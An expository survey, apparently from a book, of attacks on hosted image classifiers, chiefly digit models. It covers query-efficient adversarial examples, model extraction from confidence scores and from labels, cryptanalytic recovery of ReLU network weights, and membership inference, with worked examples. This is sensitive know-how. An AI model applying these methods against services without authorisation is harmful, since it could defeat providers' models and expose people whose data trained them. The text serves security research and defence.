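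Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, needed far fewer queries because they let substitutes do most of the work. They took 20 ready-made networks, gave each a weight w_i, and looked for the change δ that minimises

Σ w_i · L_i(x + δ), with Σ w_i = 1.

L_i is low when network i makes the error the attacker wants. For any set of weights, the attacker can calculate δ on their own computer with ordinary gradients. They use queries only to find good weights, so the search has 20 dimensions instead of tens of thousands.

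The attacker starts with equal weights of 1/20 and sends the resulting image to the target. If it fails, the attacker picks one network, makes one image with that network's weight slightly higher and another with it slightly lower, and sends both. The next round starts from the weights of whichever image came closer to fooling the target. Each round adds two queries, so the total rises from one to three to five. Making each image took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card, which is a minor delay when so few are needed.

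On VGG-19, a local target, the first image produced the chosen class 54% of the time through transfer alone. Within 50 queries the rate rose to 96%. The feedback clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable because the substitutes came from the same software library as the target, were trained on the same photographs, and included two models closely related to VGG-19.

The attacker had none of those advantages against Google's service. Cai and colleagues chose 100 photographs that Google labelled correctly and allowed changes of at most 12/255, or about 0.05. Their attack succeeded on 91% of the photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries. An earlier attack by Huang and Zhang, which searches among the patterns produced by a trained generator, needed eight queries in a similar test.

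An attack counted as a success if it changed Google's top label to any other label. This is much easier than removing three labels, and easier still than making Google label a photograph of skiers "dog". In Ilyas and colleagues' example, Google gave "Dog" 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" 87%. Swapping two labels like these on a real photograph of a dog would count as a success, even though Google still recognised the dog. The fall from 314 queries to 2.9 is therefore not a hundredfold improvement on the same task.

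The average of 2.9 queries also seems to leave out the failures. Cai and colleagues ran the attack for up to 50 queries. At that limit, nine failures alone would add 4.5 queries to the average over 100 images, so either the average covers only the successes or the limit on Google was lower.

The method can also work on a service that returns only labels. The attacker runs the search against a local substitute network, saves each image it produces, and sends them to the real target one after another until one succeeds. In a test on six local models, this fooled five of them almost every time. The sixth was a vision transformer, which differs in type from most of the substitutes. Sending the whole series instead of one image raised the success rate on it from 18% to 63%.

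An attacker targeting a digit-recognition service would have to train the 20 substitute models, because software libraries mostly offer models for photographs. Digit networks are small, so this training would not take long.

### Amazon, Baidu and more recent tests

*DP-TRAE* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines transfer and queries to protect people's photographs from unauthorised recognition. Each altered picture contains hidden information that lets its owner restore the original. The attack starts with an adversarial example made on substitute models. It then adjusts blocks of neighbouring pixels, records which blocks lowered the target's confidence most, and returns to those areas every fifth step.

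Du and colleagues tried the search on 50 photographs with Baidu's object recognition service, aiming to make all of its top three categories wrong. They report a success rate of 92% but no query count. Baidu misclassified many of the images before the search had finished, and they attribute this to the strength of the starting examples. Transfer may therefore account for much of the result.

Wang and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition with at most 400 queries per image. Each pixel took eight queries, so they could change at most 50 pixels, though each by any amount. In their examples, the score of the correct class fell, sometimes to zero. They give no success rate, and a lower score for the correct class doesn't necessarily put a wrong class above it. Fifty pixels is a much larger share of an MNIST digit (more than 6%) than of one of their photographs (less than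 0.1%).

| Test | Service | What counts as success | Result | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Google | "Dog" becomes the top label for skiers | One example | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Google | The original top three labels disappear | 84% of 50 | 314 on average, successes only |
| Cai and colleagues | Google | Any other label takes the top place | 91% of 100 | 2.9 on average |
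| Du and colleagues | Baidu | The top three categories are wrong | 92% of 50 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Google and Amazon | The correct class loses confidence | Examples only | At most 400 |

None of these tests used handwritten digits or road signs. The evidence for those comes from models that the researchers controlled, in Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues' attacks on MNIST and the results on CIFAR-10, whose images are the size of a small sign image but show different subjects. A ten-class digit service would in some ways be an easier target than Google's, because its classes are known, its images are small, and it may return a score for each class. But an attack could no longer succeed by swapping two labels with nearly the same meaning, because every change of label would be a real misreading.

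### Surviving image compression

A picture may pass through several programs before a model reads it. JPEG compression, for example, makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, which may include some of the attacker's changes. Du and colleagues used local models to measure how often attacks still worked after this and other kinds of processing. Without any processing, each attack that relied on queries alone succeeded at least 94% of the time on its intended target.

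| Attack | After JPEG compression | After blurring | After random resizing and padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimBA (random changes, keeping those that help) | 20.3% | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| SimBA with smooth wave patterns | 23.5% | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| SurFree (a geometric search without substitutes) | 54.0% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Du and colleagues' combination of transfer and queries | 82.3% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

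Du and colleagues attribute their method's lead to weaknesses that many models share, which the substitute models help to find. Another possible explanation is how far each image lies past the decision boundary. A pure search usually stops as soon as the label changes, so its image lies just past the boundary, and slight processing can push it back. An example that starts from a strong attack on substitute models may already lie well inside the wrong class. An attacker could test this explanation by letting the pure search continue after its first success.

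Despite the low figures, a service can't necessarily protect itself by compressing every picture it receives, because the attacker's queries would pass through the same compression and the search would keep only the changes that survived it. Compression is a bigger obstacle when it affects only the final image, for instance when the attacker develops that image through a direct connection to the model but has to submit it through a bank's app.

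## What confidence scores reveal about a digit model and its training data

An attacker can work out a linear hosted model from a few hundred confidence scores, and then doesn't have to start a new search for each image. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit model on Amazon Machine Learning this way for about seven cents. Attackers can also use scores to learn something about a model's training images, though the evidence for this is much weaker for digits.

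### Four grades of copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, grade copies by how closely they match the original.

| Grade | What the copy must do |
| --- | --- |
| Similar accuracy | Read digits correctly about as often as the original |
| High fidelity | Give the same label as the original on a stated kind of image, mistakes included |
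| Same function | Give the same output as the original on every possible input |
| Same weights | Have the same layout and the same stored numbers |

An attacker who wants a free digit reader needs only a copy with accuracy similar to the original's. An attacker preparing adversarial examples prefers a high-fidelity copy, which also reproduces the original's mistakes, because examples made on it fool the original more often.

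Retraining does not reliably produce a high-fidelity copy of a model, even with the original training data. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a test on neural networks in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, and the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity.

No finite number of test images can prove that two models compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case. For a linear model, the check requires only simple algebra.

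### The digit model on Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues used Digits, a set of 1,797 handwritten digits that comes with a popular software library. Each image has only 64 pixels, compared with 784 in MNIST. They had Amazon train a logistic regression on these images. For each of the ten classes, the model has one weight per pixel and one constant, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknown numbers.

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (Tramèr et al., 2016) describes copying a digit model hosted on Amazon with 650 queries, for which Amazon returned confidence values with up to 16 significant digits. The attack took 70 seconds and cost about $0.07, at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. The copy gave the same label as the original model on every test input, both ordinary digits and random images.

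The researchers had trained the target model in their own account and switched off quantile binning, a transformation that Amazon applied to numeric inputs by default. Their use of their own account matters less here than in attacks that fool a model, because Amazon didn't let customers download their models, and a real customer could have copied their own model to stop paying for predictions. The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on the size of its training set.

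### Why the scores give away the model

The model's raw score for class i, before the softmax, is

z_i = w_i · x + β_i,

where x is the image, w_i is the list of weights for that class and β_i is its constant. The confidence values are

p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

The sum in the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker divides one confidence value by another. Taking the logarithm leaves

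ln(p_i / p_k) = (w_i − w_k) · x + (β_i − β_k).

The right-hand side is linear in the pixels. The attacker knows x and can calculate the left-hand side from the service's answer, so each query gives linear equations in the unknown differences.

In a simple example, a service sorts two-pixel images into "1", "4" and "7". An attacker sends a black image and then lights one pixel at a time.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | "1" | "4" | "7" |
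| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Compare "1" with "7" first. On the black image, the log ratio is ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.693, which is the difference between the two constants. Lighting the left pixel brings the ratio down to ln(0.20/0.20) = 0, so the left pixel's weight for "1" is 0.693 lower than its weight for "7". Lighting the right pixel leaves the log ratio at 0.693, so its two weights are equal. The same steps for "4" and "7" complete the solution:

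ln(p₁/p₇) = 0.693 − 0.693 · left

ln(p₄/p₇) = 1.099 · left − 1.099 · right

The attacker can now predict the confidence values the service would return for an image it has never received. For a left pixel of 0.5 and a right pixel of 1, the log ratios are 0.347 and −0.549, so the confidence values for "1", "4" and "7" are in the ratio 1.414 : 0.577 : 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.473, 0.193 and 0.334.

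Tramèr and colleagues solved the two-class case directly this way. Log ratios also make the problem linear for more classes, though the researchers describe those equations as non-linear with no analytic solution, which is true of the softmax formula as it stands. They instead used an ordinary training program to adjust the copy until its confidence values matched Amazon's. With a penalty on large weights, the function being minimized has only one lowest point, so the search can't get stuck on a poor solution.

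The algebra required only 65 queries for the Amazon model, one with a black image and one for each pixel, but the attack used ten times as many. A local test suggests that the extra queries helped the solver rather than supplying missing information. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, the log ratios would need only 106 queries, but 265 queries gave 99.96% fidelity on test data and 530 gave 100%.

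An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a finite-difference attack needs 785 queries to measure the gradient at a single digit, one for the original image and one for each pixel. If the model is linear, the confidence scores from those 785 queries determine it completely, for every possible input. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries against their own logistic regression model on Amazon and ignored the confidence values. Had they used those values, and had the values not been binned, they could have copied the model exactly with slightly fewer queries.

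### What the answers can't determine

Suppose that the provider adds the same list of numbers v to the weights of every class, and the same number b to every constant. Each raw score rises by v · x + b, and the new confidence value is

e^{z_i + v·x + b} / Σ_j e^{z_j + v·x + b} = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

The factor e^{v·x + b} appears in every term and cancels, so an attacker cannot detect the change with any query. Only differences between classes affect the answers, so the attacker can recover only those differences. In the two-pixel example, the model has nine parameters, but the attacker can recover only six differences. Amazon's digit model has 650 parameters and 585 recoverable differences.

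The attacker can simply set all the weights for one class to zero and express the other classes relative to it. The copy is then the same function as the original, but its weights are probably different. This makes no difference to someone who wants to fool the model. With the usual cost, J = −ln p_y, the gradient for an image of class y is

∇ₓ J = Σ_j p_j w_j − w_y.

Adding v to every class's weights leaves the gradient unchanged. The confidence values add up to 1, so the weighted sum changes by v, and subtracting w_y, which also contains the added v, cancels that change. The fast gradient sign method therefore works exactly as well on the copy as it would with the provider's own weights.

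The attacker can sometimes make a good guess at the stored weights. If training penalises the squares of the weights and runs until it reaches the minimum, each pixel's weights must add up to zero across the classes, because adding the same number to all of them would leave the confidence scores unchanged but increase the sum of the squares.

This ambiguity is specific to the softmax formula. BigML, another hosting company, trained a separate yes-or-no model for each class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With that formula, adding the same vector to every class's weights generally changes the outputs, and the log ratios of the scores are no longer linear in the input. An attacker who doesn't know which formula a service uses can train a copy with each one on the same outputs and keep the copy that fits. Tramèr and colleagues worked out some of Amazon's undocumented choices by this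 kind of trial and error.

### When the service transforms the pixels first

Some transformations, such as rescaling each pixel before applying the weights, don't protect a linear model. The weighted sum is still linear in the original pixels, so the attacker recovers weights that already include the rescaling.

Quantile binning is more of an obstacle. The service divides each pixel's range into bins that hold equal numbers of training values, and replaces the pixel with one yes-or-no input per bin. Changing a pixel's brightness then has no effect on the score until the pixel crosses into another bin, when the score jumps. The log ratio is linear in these inputs, but the attacker doesn't know the bin boundaries.

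The attacker can find the bin boundaries by varying one pixel and bisecting wherever the output changes. Tramèr and colleagues located them to within 0.001. They could then apply the same binning on their own computer and solve for the weights as before. Amazon made this easier by accepting incomplete queries. It set all the bins for a missing input to zero, so an attacker could isolate a single unknown by filling in only one value.

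They tried this on three datasets with Amazon's default settings. Copying the model took 278 queries for an artificial dataset with two inputs and 644 for flower measurements with four inputs. The largest dataset, census records, took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. Every copied model matched the original on all tested inputs.

None of these three datasets contained images. The two smaller ones took about 140 to 160 queries per input feature. At that ratio, a Digits model would take roughly 9,000 to 10,000 queries and cost about $1, and an MNIST model would take over 100,000 queries, or about three hours at Amazon's speed of ten a second. These estimates are rough because the count depends on the number of bins and on how the pixel values are distributed. Even so, binning would have raised the price of a digit model from cents to a few dollars.

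The search also reveals information about the training data. If a pixel has four bins, the middle boundary is that pixel's median brightness in the training set. An attacker who finds the boundaries for every pixel learns roughly how brightness is distributed at each pixel across the training images, without having seen them.

### Copying from labels alone

A service that returns only labels gives the attacker no ratios to work with. But a point exactly on the boundary between two classes still provides an equation, because the two raw scores are equal there. For a two-class linear model, that equation is

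w · x + β = 0.

Lowd and Meek had used this idea in 2005, finding boundary points by bisection. On the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, the method took about 2,050 queries on average, compared with 41 when the model returned scores.

Labels reveal less about a model than confidence scores do. Multiplying the weights w and the bias β by the same positive number doesn't move the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels can't recover the overall size of the weights, which sets the confidence scores. A copy made from labels can therefore match every label the service returns and still give confidence scores that are far too high or too low.

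Lowd and Meek's method doesn't extend to ten classes, so for digits Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy of the target model in rounds. They labelled random inputs with the target's answers, trained the copy on them, and chose the next inputs near the copy's class boundaries, where it was least certain. Exceeding 99.9% fidelity on the Digits model took 65,000 queries, 100 times as many as the attack that used confidence scores.

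They ran this test on a local model. At Amazon's prices and speed, 65,000 queries would have cost $6.50 and taken just under two hours. Rounding or hiding scores therefore makes copying a small linear model slower, but not expensive. An attacker who only wants adversarial examples can use a much less accurate copy, as Papernot and colleagues had shown with their substitute models.

### Training images stored in the model

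The weights of an ordinary logistic regression are a blend of everything it learned from, so solving for them doesn't directly produce a training image. Kernel logistic regression is different, because it keeps some of its training images as part of the model. Its raw score for class i is

z_i = Σ_r α_{i,r} K(x, x_r) + β_i.

Here x_r are the stored training images, K measures how similar the new image x is to each of them, and α_{i,r} is the weight on that similarity for class i. The unknowns an attacker has to solve for include the pixels of x_r.

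Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 digits in the Digits set. It had 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights and ten constants. To solve for them, they used 50,000 equations from 5,000 queries, each of which returned ten confidence values, and started the search from random images. The recovered images they show are recognisable as particular training digits.

In a second test, the model stored all 1,257 training images, but the attacker's copy could store only ten. The recovered images looked like the average of each digit class. An attacker would learn little about anyone's handwriting from an average 7, but it would be useful for the crude attack that shifts a digit towards the average of another class.

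Both tests ran locally, and none of the cloud services offered this kind of model at the time. In the first test, the attacker also knew how many images the model stored. The results show a risk in one unusual design and don't apply to the logistic regressions and neural networks that the cloud platforms trained.

Model inversion, a more general technique, searches for the input that the model assigns to a class with the highest confidence. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a model that recognised 40 people's faces, then ran the search on the copy. This produced a picture of each person with about a twentieth of the queries that searching directly on the service would have taken.

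Inversion reveals much less about digits than about faces. Each class in the face model is one person, so a typical member of the class is a portrait of that person, while a typical member of the class "7" is only a generic 7. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out that inversion doesn't recover an actual training record. When they inverted a model that recognises ten kinds of object, they got unrecognisable pictures.

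### Testing whether an image was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has an image tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The attack usually works because of overfitting. A model that has partly memorised its training images tends to be more accurate and more confident on them than on new ones.

Shokri and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise this difference. The attacker trains several shadow models, which imitate the target, on similar data. If the target is on a cloud platform, the attacker can train the shadow models on the same platform without knowing what algorithm it runs. The attacker knows which images each shadow model learned from, so they can collect its confidence values on those images and on others, label them "in" or "out", and train the classifier to tell them apart. To test an image, they query the target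 once and run the classifier on the confidence values it returns.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested whether a digit model's confidence scores reveal which images it was trained on. The target model was trained on 10,000 MNIST images with the Google Prediction API, and the attack used 50 shadow models built to imitate it. Half of the test images came from the target's training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of the images that the attack identified as training images, 51.7% were.

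The same method did far better on shopping records, which the target model sorted into 100 types of customer. Its median precision across those types was 94% on Google's platform and 74% on Amazon's with default settings. Shokri and colleagues didn't attack a digit model on Amazon's platform, although the Amazon result is sometimes quoted as if it applied to hosted models in general.

| Google-trained model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Precision of the attack |
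| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 10 classes | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Shokri and colleagues attribute the failure on MNIST to the small number of classes and the lack of variety within each. The shopping results fit the first explanation, but the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data also grew with the number of classes, so the effects of the gap and the class count are hard to separate. They didn't test traffic signs. A sign model might leak more than a digit model because it has more classes, but a good one would also have a small accuracy gap, which might limit the leak.

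A much simpler attack puts the 51.7% in perspective. The attacker guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. With equal numbers of training and new images, the precision of this guess is

training accuracy / (training accuracy + test accuracy).

A simple guess would reach 0.984 / 1.912 = 51.5% for the MNIST model, so the confidence values and the 50 shadow models added almost nothing. The same guess would reach only 60.3% for the shopping model with 100 classes, where the scores made a large difference.

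### Unusual digits

An attack whose average accuracy is close to guessing can still identify a few images easily. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) looked for such images in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*. They trained reference models on other data and used them to find digits with few close neighbours, on the theory that an unusual image influences the model in a way no other image would. They selected 16 of 20,000 MNIST images.

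For each selected image, they measured how well the reference models, which had not been trained on it, predicted its label. This gave the range of losses to expect if the image was not in the target's training set. They then measured the target's loss on the image. If a loss that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, they concluded that the target had been trained on the image.

The test was repeated on 100 convolutional networks, each trained on 10,000 images, with every selected image in exactly half of the training sets. The attack found 591 of the 800 cases in which a selected image was in the training set and raised 42 false alarms, a precision of 93.4%. With a stricter threshold, it found 195 cases and raised no false alarms.

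These networks ran on the researchers' own machines. They generalised well, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The attacker also had 40,000 other MNIST images for building the reference models. The attack covers only 16 of the 20,000 images, but those may be the ones that matter most. If a bank trained a model on its customers' handwriting, the customers with the strangest digits would be the easiest to detect in the training data and the easiest to recognise from their writing.

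### Membership from labels alone

All of these attacks except the simple guess need scores. For a linear model, however, an image's confidence is closely tied to its distance from the class boundary. With two classes, the distance is

ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. An attacker who can measure the distance doesn't need the score, and the label-only search methods that look for the smallest adversarial change measure exactly that. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that training images do tend to lie further from the boundary than other images.

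In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues used HopSkipJump to measure an image's distance from the model's decision boundary, and counted it as a training image if it was far enough away. They also tried shifting the image by a pixel or two and checking whether the predicted label stayed the same. Their MNIST targets were local models trained on only 1,000 images, which makes overfitting more likely.

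| Attack on the MNIST model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guess "in" if the label is correct | 53.2% |
| Confidence scores | 55.7% |
| Shifted images, labels only | 53.9% |
| Distance to the boundary, labels only | 57.8% |
| Distance and shifts combined, labels only | 58.7% |

Labels alone were therefore enough to match the attack that used scores, or even slightly beat it. The drawback is the number of queries. In their tests on colour photographs, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per image and the combined attack about 12,500. At the price they quote, 2,500 queries cost $0.25, which is affordable for one suspicious document but not for a million. If the target is a linear model that returns scores, copying it first is far cheaper, because the attacker can then calculate the confidence for any number of images without more queries.

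An accuracy of 58.7% is also less useful than it sounds. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks generally found nearly all the training images. If that was true on MNIST, the combined attack must also have wrongly flagged about 83% of the other images. Half of their test images came from the training set, but a real attacker might have 100,000 candidates, of which only 1,000 were used for training. The attack would then flag about 83,000 images, and only about one in 80 of those would be a training image.

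Researchers have since focused more on how many training images an attack can find with very few false alarms. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks do poorly by this measure and typically need many queries, and it proposes a one-shot attack. For digits, the 16 unusual images that Long and colleagues identified are stronger evidence of a privacy risk than any of the averages, but their attack requires confidence scores.

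## Recovering the weights of deep networks

An attacker can solve for the weights of a linear digit model using a few hundred confidence scores, but a deep network doesn't reduce to one set of linear equations. The attacker can instead train their own network on the service's answers, which may give a useful copy with different weights. Cryptographers have also developed attacks that recover the original weights, except for differences that don't affect the answers. So far these attacks have worked on one simple type of network, run by the researchers themselves.

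### Imitation

Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on a hosted model's outputs, and these only had to be good enough to produce adversarial examples. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) wanted a copy that could perform the original model's task. They copied a commercial image-analysis service for about $30, and the copy performed roughly four-fifths as well on test images.

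Training starts from random weights and stops at a set that fits the recorded answers well. Many very different sets of weights fit well, and training has no way to single out the provider's, so high fidelity is poor evidence that an attacker has the provider's weights. For example, in *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that tries to recover weights and then fills the gaps by imitation. When they removed its access to the original weights, one recovery step became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the original.

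A copy trained on the target model's answers may not match the model's output on images unlike any the attacker had sent, but the true weights would.

### What a kink gives away

The exact attacks apply to networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs plus a constant. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of the pixels. When a neuron switches, the output has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly.

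Take images of two pixels and a network with a single hidden neuron, whose weights are 2 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 3 · max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The attacker knows none of these numbers but sees the exact output of f. They hold the right pixel at 0.5 and brighten the left one. The output stays at 5 until the left pixel reaches 0.25, then climbs at a rate of 6. The attacker can locate this kink from measurements at the two ends, without searching for it in small steps. At the dark end the output is 5 with a slope of 0, at the bright end it is 9.5 with a slope of 6, and the lines through these two points cross at 0.25.

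At the kink, the attacker moves one pixel up and down by a small amount ε and calculates

[f(x + εe) + f(x − εe) − 2f(x)] / ε,

where e is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. Anything linear cancels, so in a larger network the contributions of all the other neurons would drop out and leave only the jump in slope. With ε = 0.1, the two pixels give

left: (5.6 + 5 − 10) / 0.1 = 6

right: (5.3 + 5 − 10) / 0.1 = 3.

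The jumps are in the ratio 2 to 1, like the weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, state the general rule that, for a first-layer neuron with weights w, a step in direction Δ produces a jump of g · |w · Δ|. The factor g depends on the later layers and is the same for every direction at that kink. Here g is 3.

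Because of the absolute value, weights of 2 and −1 would also give jumps of 6 and 3. The attacker can tell the two cases apart by moving both pixels together, which gives a jump of 9 if the weights have the same sign and 3 if they have opposite signs. The total at the kink must be zero, and 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, so the constant is −1. For a first-layer neuron that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, these measurements take about 3,100 queries once the attacker has found a kink.

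### The remaining sign and the next layer

One sign is still open. A neuron with weights −2 and −1 and a constant of +1 switches at exactly the same images, but it is on where the other is off. In the example, the attacker can see that the output is flat on one side. In a full network the other neurons give the output a slope on both sides, and the identity

max(0, z) = max(0, −z) + z

means that a wrong guess changes the output only by a linear term, which other neurons could be supplying. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations of signs, far too many to try.

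*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes a way round this that Canales-Martínez and colleagues found in 2024. The attacker chooses a small change to the image that moves the target neuron by ε but the other neurons in its layer by only about ε/√d, where d is the number of neurons in the layer. The target neuron passes its change forward only when it is on, so the output tends to change faster on the side of the kink where the neuron is active. A single comparison can give the wrong answer, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many kinks of the same neuron.

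Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any image and treat those as the inputs to the second. The set of images at which a deeper neuron switches on or off is bent in pixel space but flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Some of those outputs are zero at any given kink, so the kink gives no information about their weights. The attacker therefore has to collect several kinks for each deeper neuron, until every input has been nonzero at least once.

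### Order and scale

Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's outputs, so no number of queries can determine the neurons' order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10^507 possible orders.

The scale of each neuron is open too. In the example,

3 · max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 6 · max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5).

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor, leaves the network's function unchanged. A negative factor would change the function because the neuron would switch on for the wrong inputs. An attack therefore has to determine the sign of this factor for each neuron, but not its size.

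Biswas and colleagues show that, as in a linear model, labels also do not determine the output layer's overall scale or anything added equally to every class's score. This ambiguity does not help the provider much, because every equivalent version of the network gives the same labels.

### Attacks on exact outputs

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used kinks to recover a network trained on MNIST. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, a single output and about 100,000 parameters (weights and constants). The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. For most networks, however, the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially, roughly doubling with every added neuron.

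The vote used by Canales-Martínez and colleagues finds the signs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, and recovered the signs in about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. They relied on the 2020 method to find the weights up to sign. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* combined the two methods into a complete attack, but on networks with no more than 100 neurons in two hidden layers. On these networks, finding the weights up to sign took most of the time.

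All of these attacks assume that the service returns its raw outputs, before the softmax, as 64-bit numbers. The researchers behind the early attacks regarded returning only a label as a defence.

### Labels in exponential time

An attacker who sees only labels can't detect a kink directly, because the label doesn't change there. But the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces, and the tilt of each piece depends on the weights of the neurons active on it.

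*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong et al., 2024) presents the first attack that recovers a deep network from labels. The attacker uses bisection to find many points on the decision boundary and measures the boundary's tilt around each one. If only one neuron in a layer is active at a point, the tilt there gives that neuron's weights. The attacker can't tell which points have this property, so they try every combination, build a network from each, and discard the networks that don't fit the data.

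With n neurons in k hidden layers, the number of calculations grows like n · 2^(n² + n + k). That is 256 for two neurons in one layer and about 2.6 × 10^34 for ten. Chen and colleagues therefore kept to networks with at most four neurons. They recovered networks with 100,000 parameters, but those had random weights and were that large because they had tens of thousands of inputs.

The MNIST experiments used five networks, each with two hidden neurons and 1,573 parameters, trained to tell one pair of digits apart. The attack took 1.1 to 1.3 million queries per network. The table shows the largest error in any recovered parameter, depending on how precisely the attacker located the boundary.

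| Digits | Accuracy of the network | Largest error, boundary to 10^−12 | Largest error, boundary to 10^−14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 90.4% | 0.0000042 | 0.00000014 |
| 2 and 3 | 85.0% | 0.0045 | 0.000029 |
| 4 and 5 | 85.7% | 0.0022 | 0.000017 |
| 6 and 7 | 92.9% | 0.0041 | 0.00013 |
| 8 and 9 | 95.0% | 0.00032 | 0.00000029 |

Locating the boundary 100 times more precisely reduced the largest error by a factor of between 30 and 1,100, with only about 15% to 25% more queries. The attacks in the study finished within several hours on a single processor core. The experiment shows that labels alone can reveal the weights, although this two-neuron network, which confuses 2 and 3 in 15% of cases, has little practical value.

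### Labels in polynomial time

Carlini and colleagues avoid trying every combination by looking for folds, the places where two flat pieces of the class boundary meet. At each fold, a neuron is exactly at its switching point.

Suppose that images have only three pixels, so that each image is a point in three-dimensional space. The points at which a first-layer neuron switches on or off form a plane. The class boundary is another surface, and it folds along a straight line where it crosses the neuron's plane. Many planes contain that line, so one fold doesn't determine the neuron's plane, but a second fold made elsewhere by the same neuron does. The direction perpendicular to the plane then gives the neuron's weights up to sign and scale. Two lines in space rarely lie in one plane by chance, so if two folds do, the attacker concludes that the same neuron made them.

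To find a fold, the attacker bisects between two images with different labels to get a point on the boundary, finds a second boundary point nearby, and follows the straight line through both points until it leaves the boundary. They then measure the boundary's tilt on each side of the fold by shifting one pixel slightly, bisecting along another pixel to get back to the boundary, and repeating this for every pixel.

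The attacker finds each neuron's sign by comparing distances. Starting at a fold, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions until it folds again. When the target neuron is active, it passes changes to later layers, so the neurons there tend to reach their own switching points sooner. The side with the shorter distance is therefore probably the active one. In a check with full access to the weights, the later neurons changed only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side. Because this difference is small, the attack takes a vote across many folds, averaging between 100 and about 1,300 per neuron depending on the layer.

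The target was a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. The attack recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision, about one part in 260,000, and got every sign right. On a 256-core computer, finding the weights up to sign and scale took about 16 hours, and finding the signs took another 8.5 hours.

The researchers tested parts of the attack separately and did not run a complete attack from outside. For each layer, they assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. They calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own weights instead of measuring it with queries. Their running times also exclude matching folds to neurons, which they estimate would take weeks if done naively. The result strongly supports the mathematics, but the resources needed in practice to attack a network through its labels were still unknown.

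### Neurons that hardly ever switch

A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack can recover a neuron only if it finds some inputs for which the neuron is on and others for which it is off. Some neurons are on for practically every input. If a neuron is off for only one random input in a billion, the attacker may need to try around a billion inputs to find one.

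Ito and colleagues looked for neurons that rarely switch in 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The MNIST networks averaged 94.7% accuracy. In each layer, they measured the probability that the most extreme neurons switched, and found that it fell exponentially with depth. The number of folds the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often that neuron switched.

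A neuron that is always off does no harm to the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on feeds into the next layer, so if the attacker leaves it out, the weights they calculate for that layer are wrong, and the error spreads to later layers.

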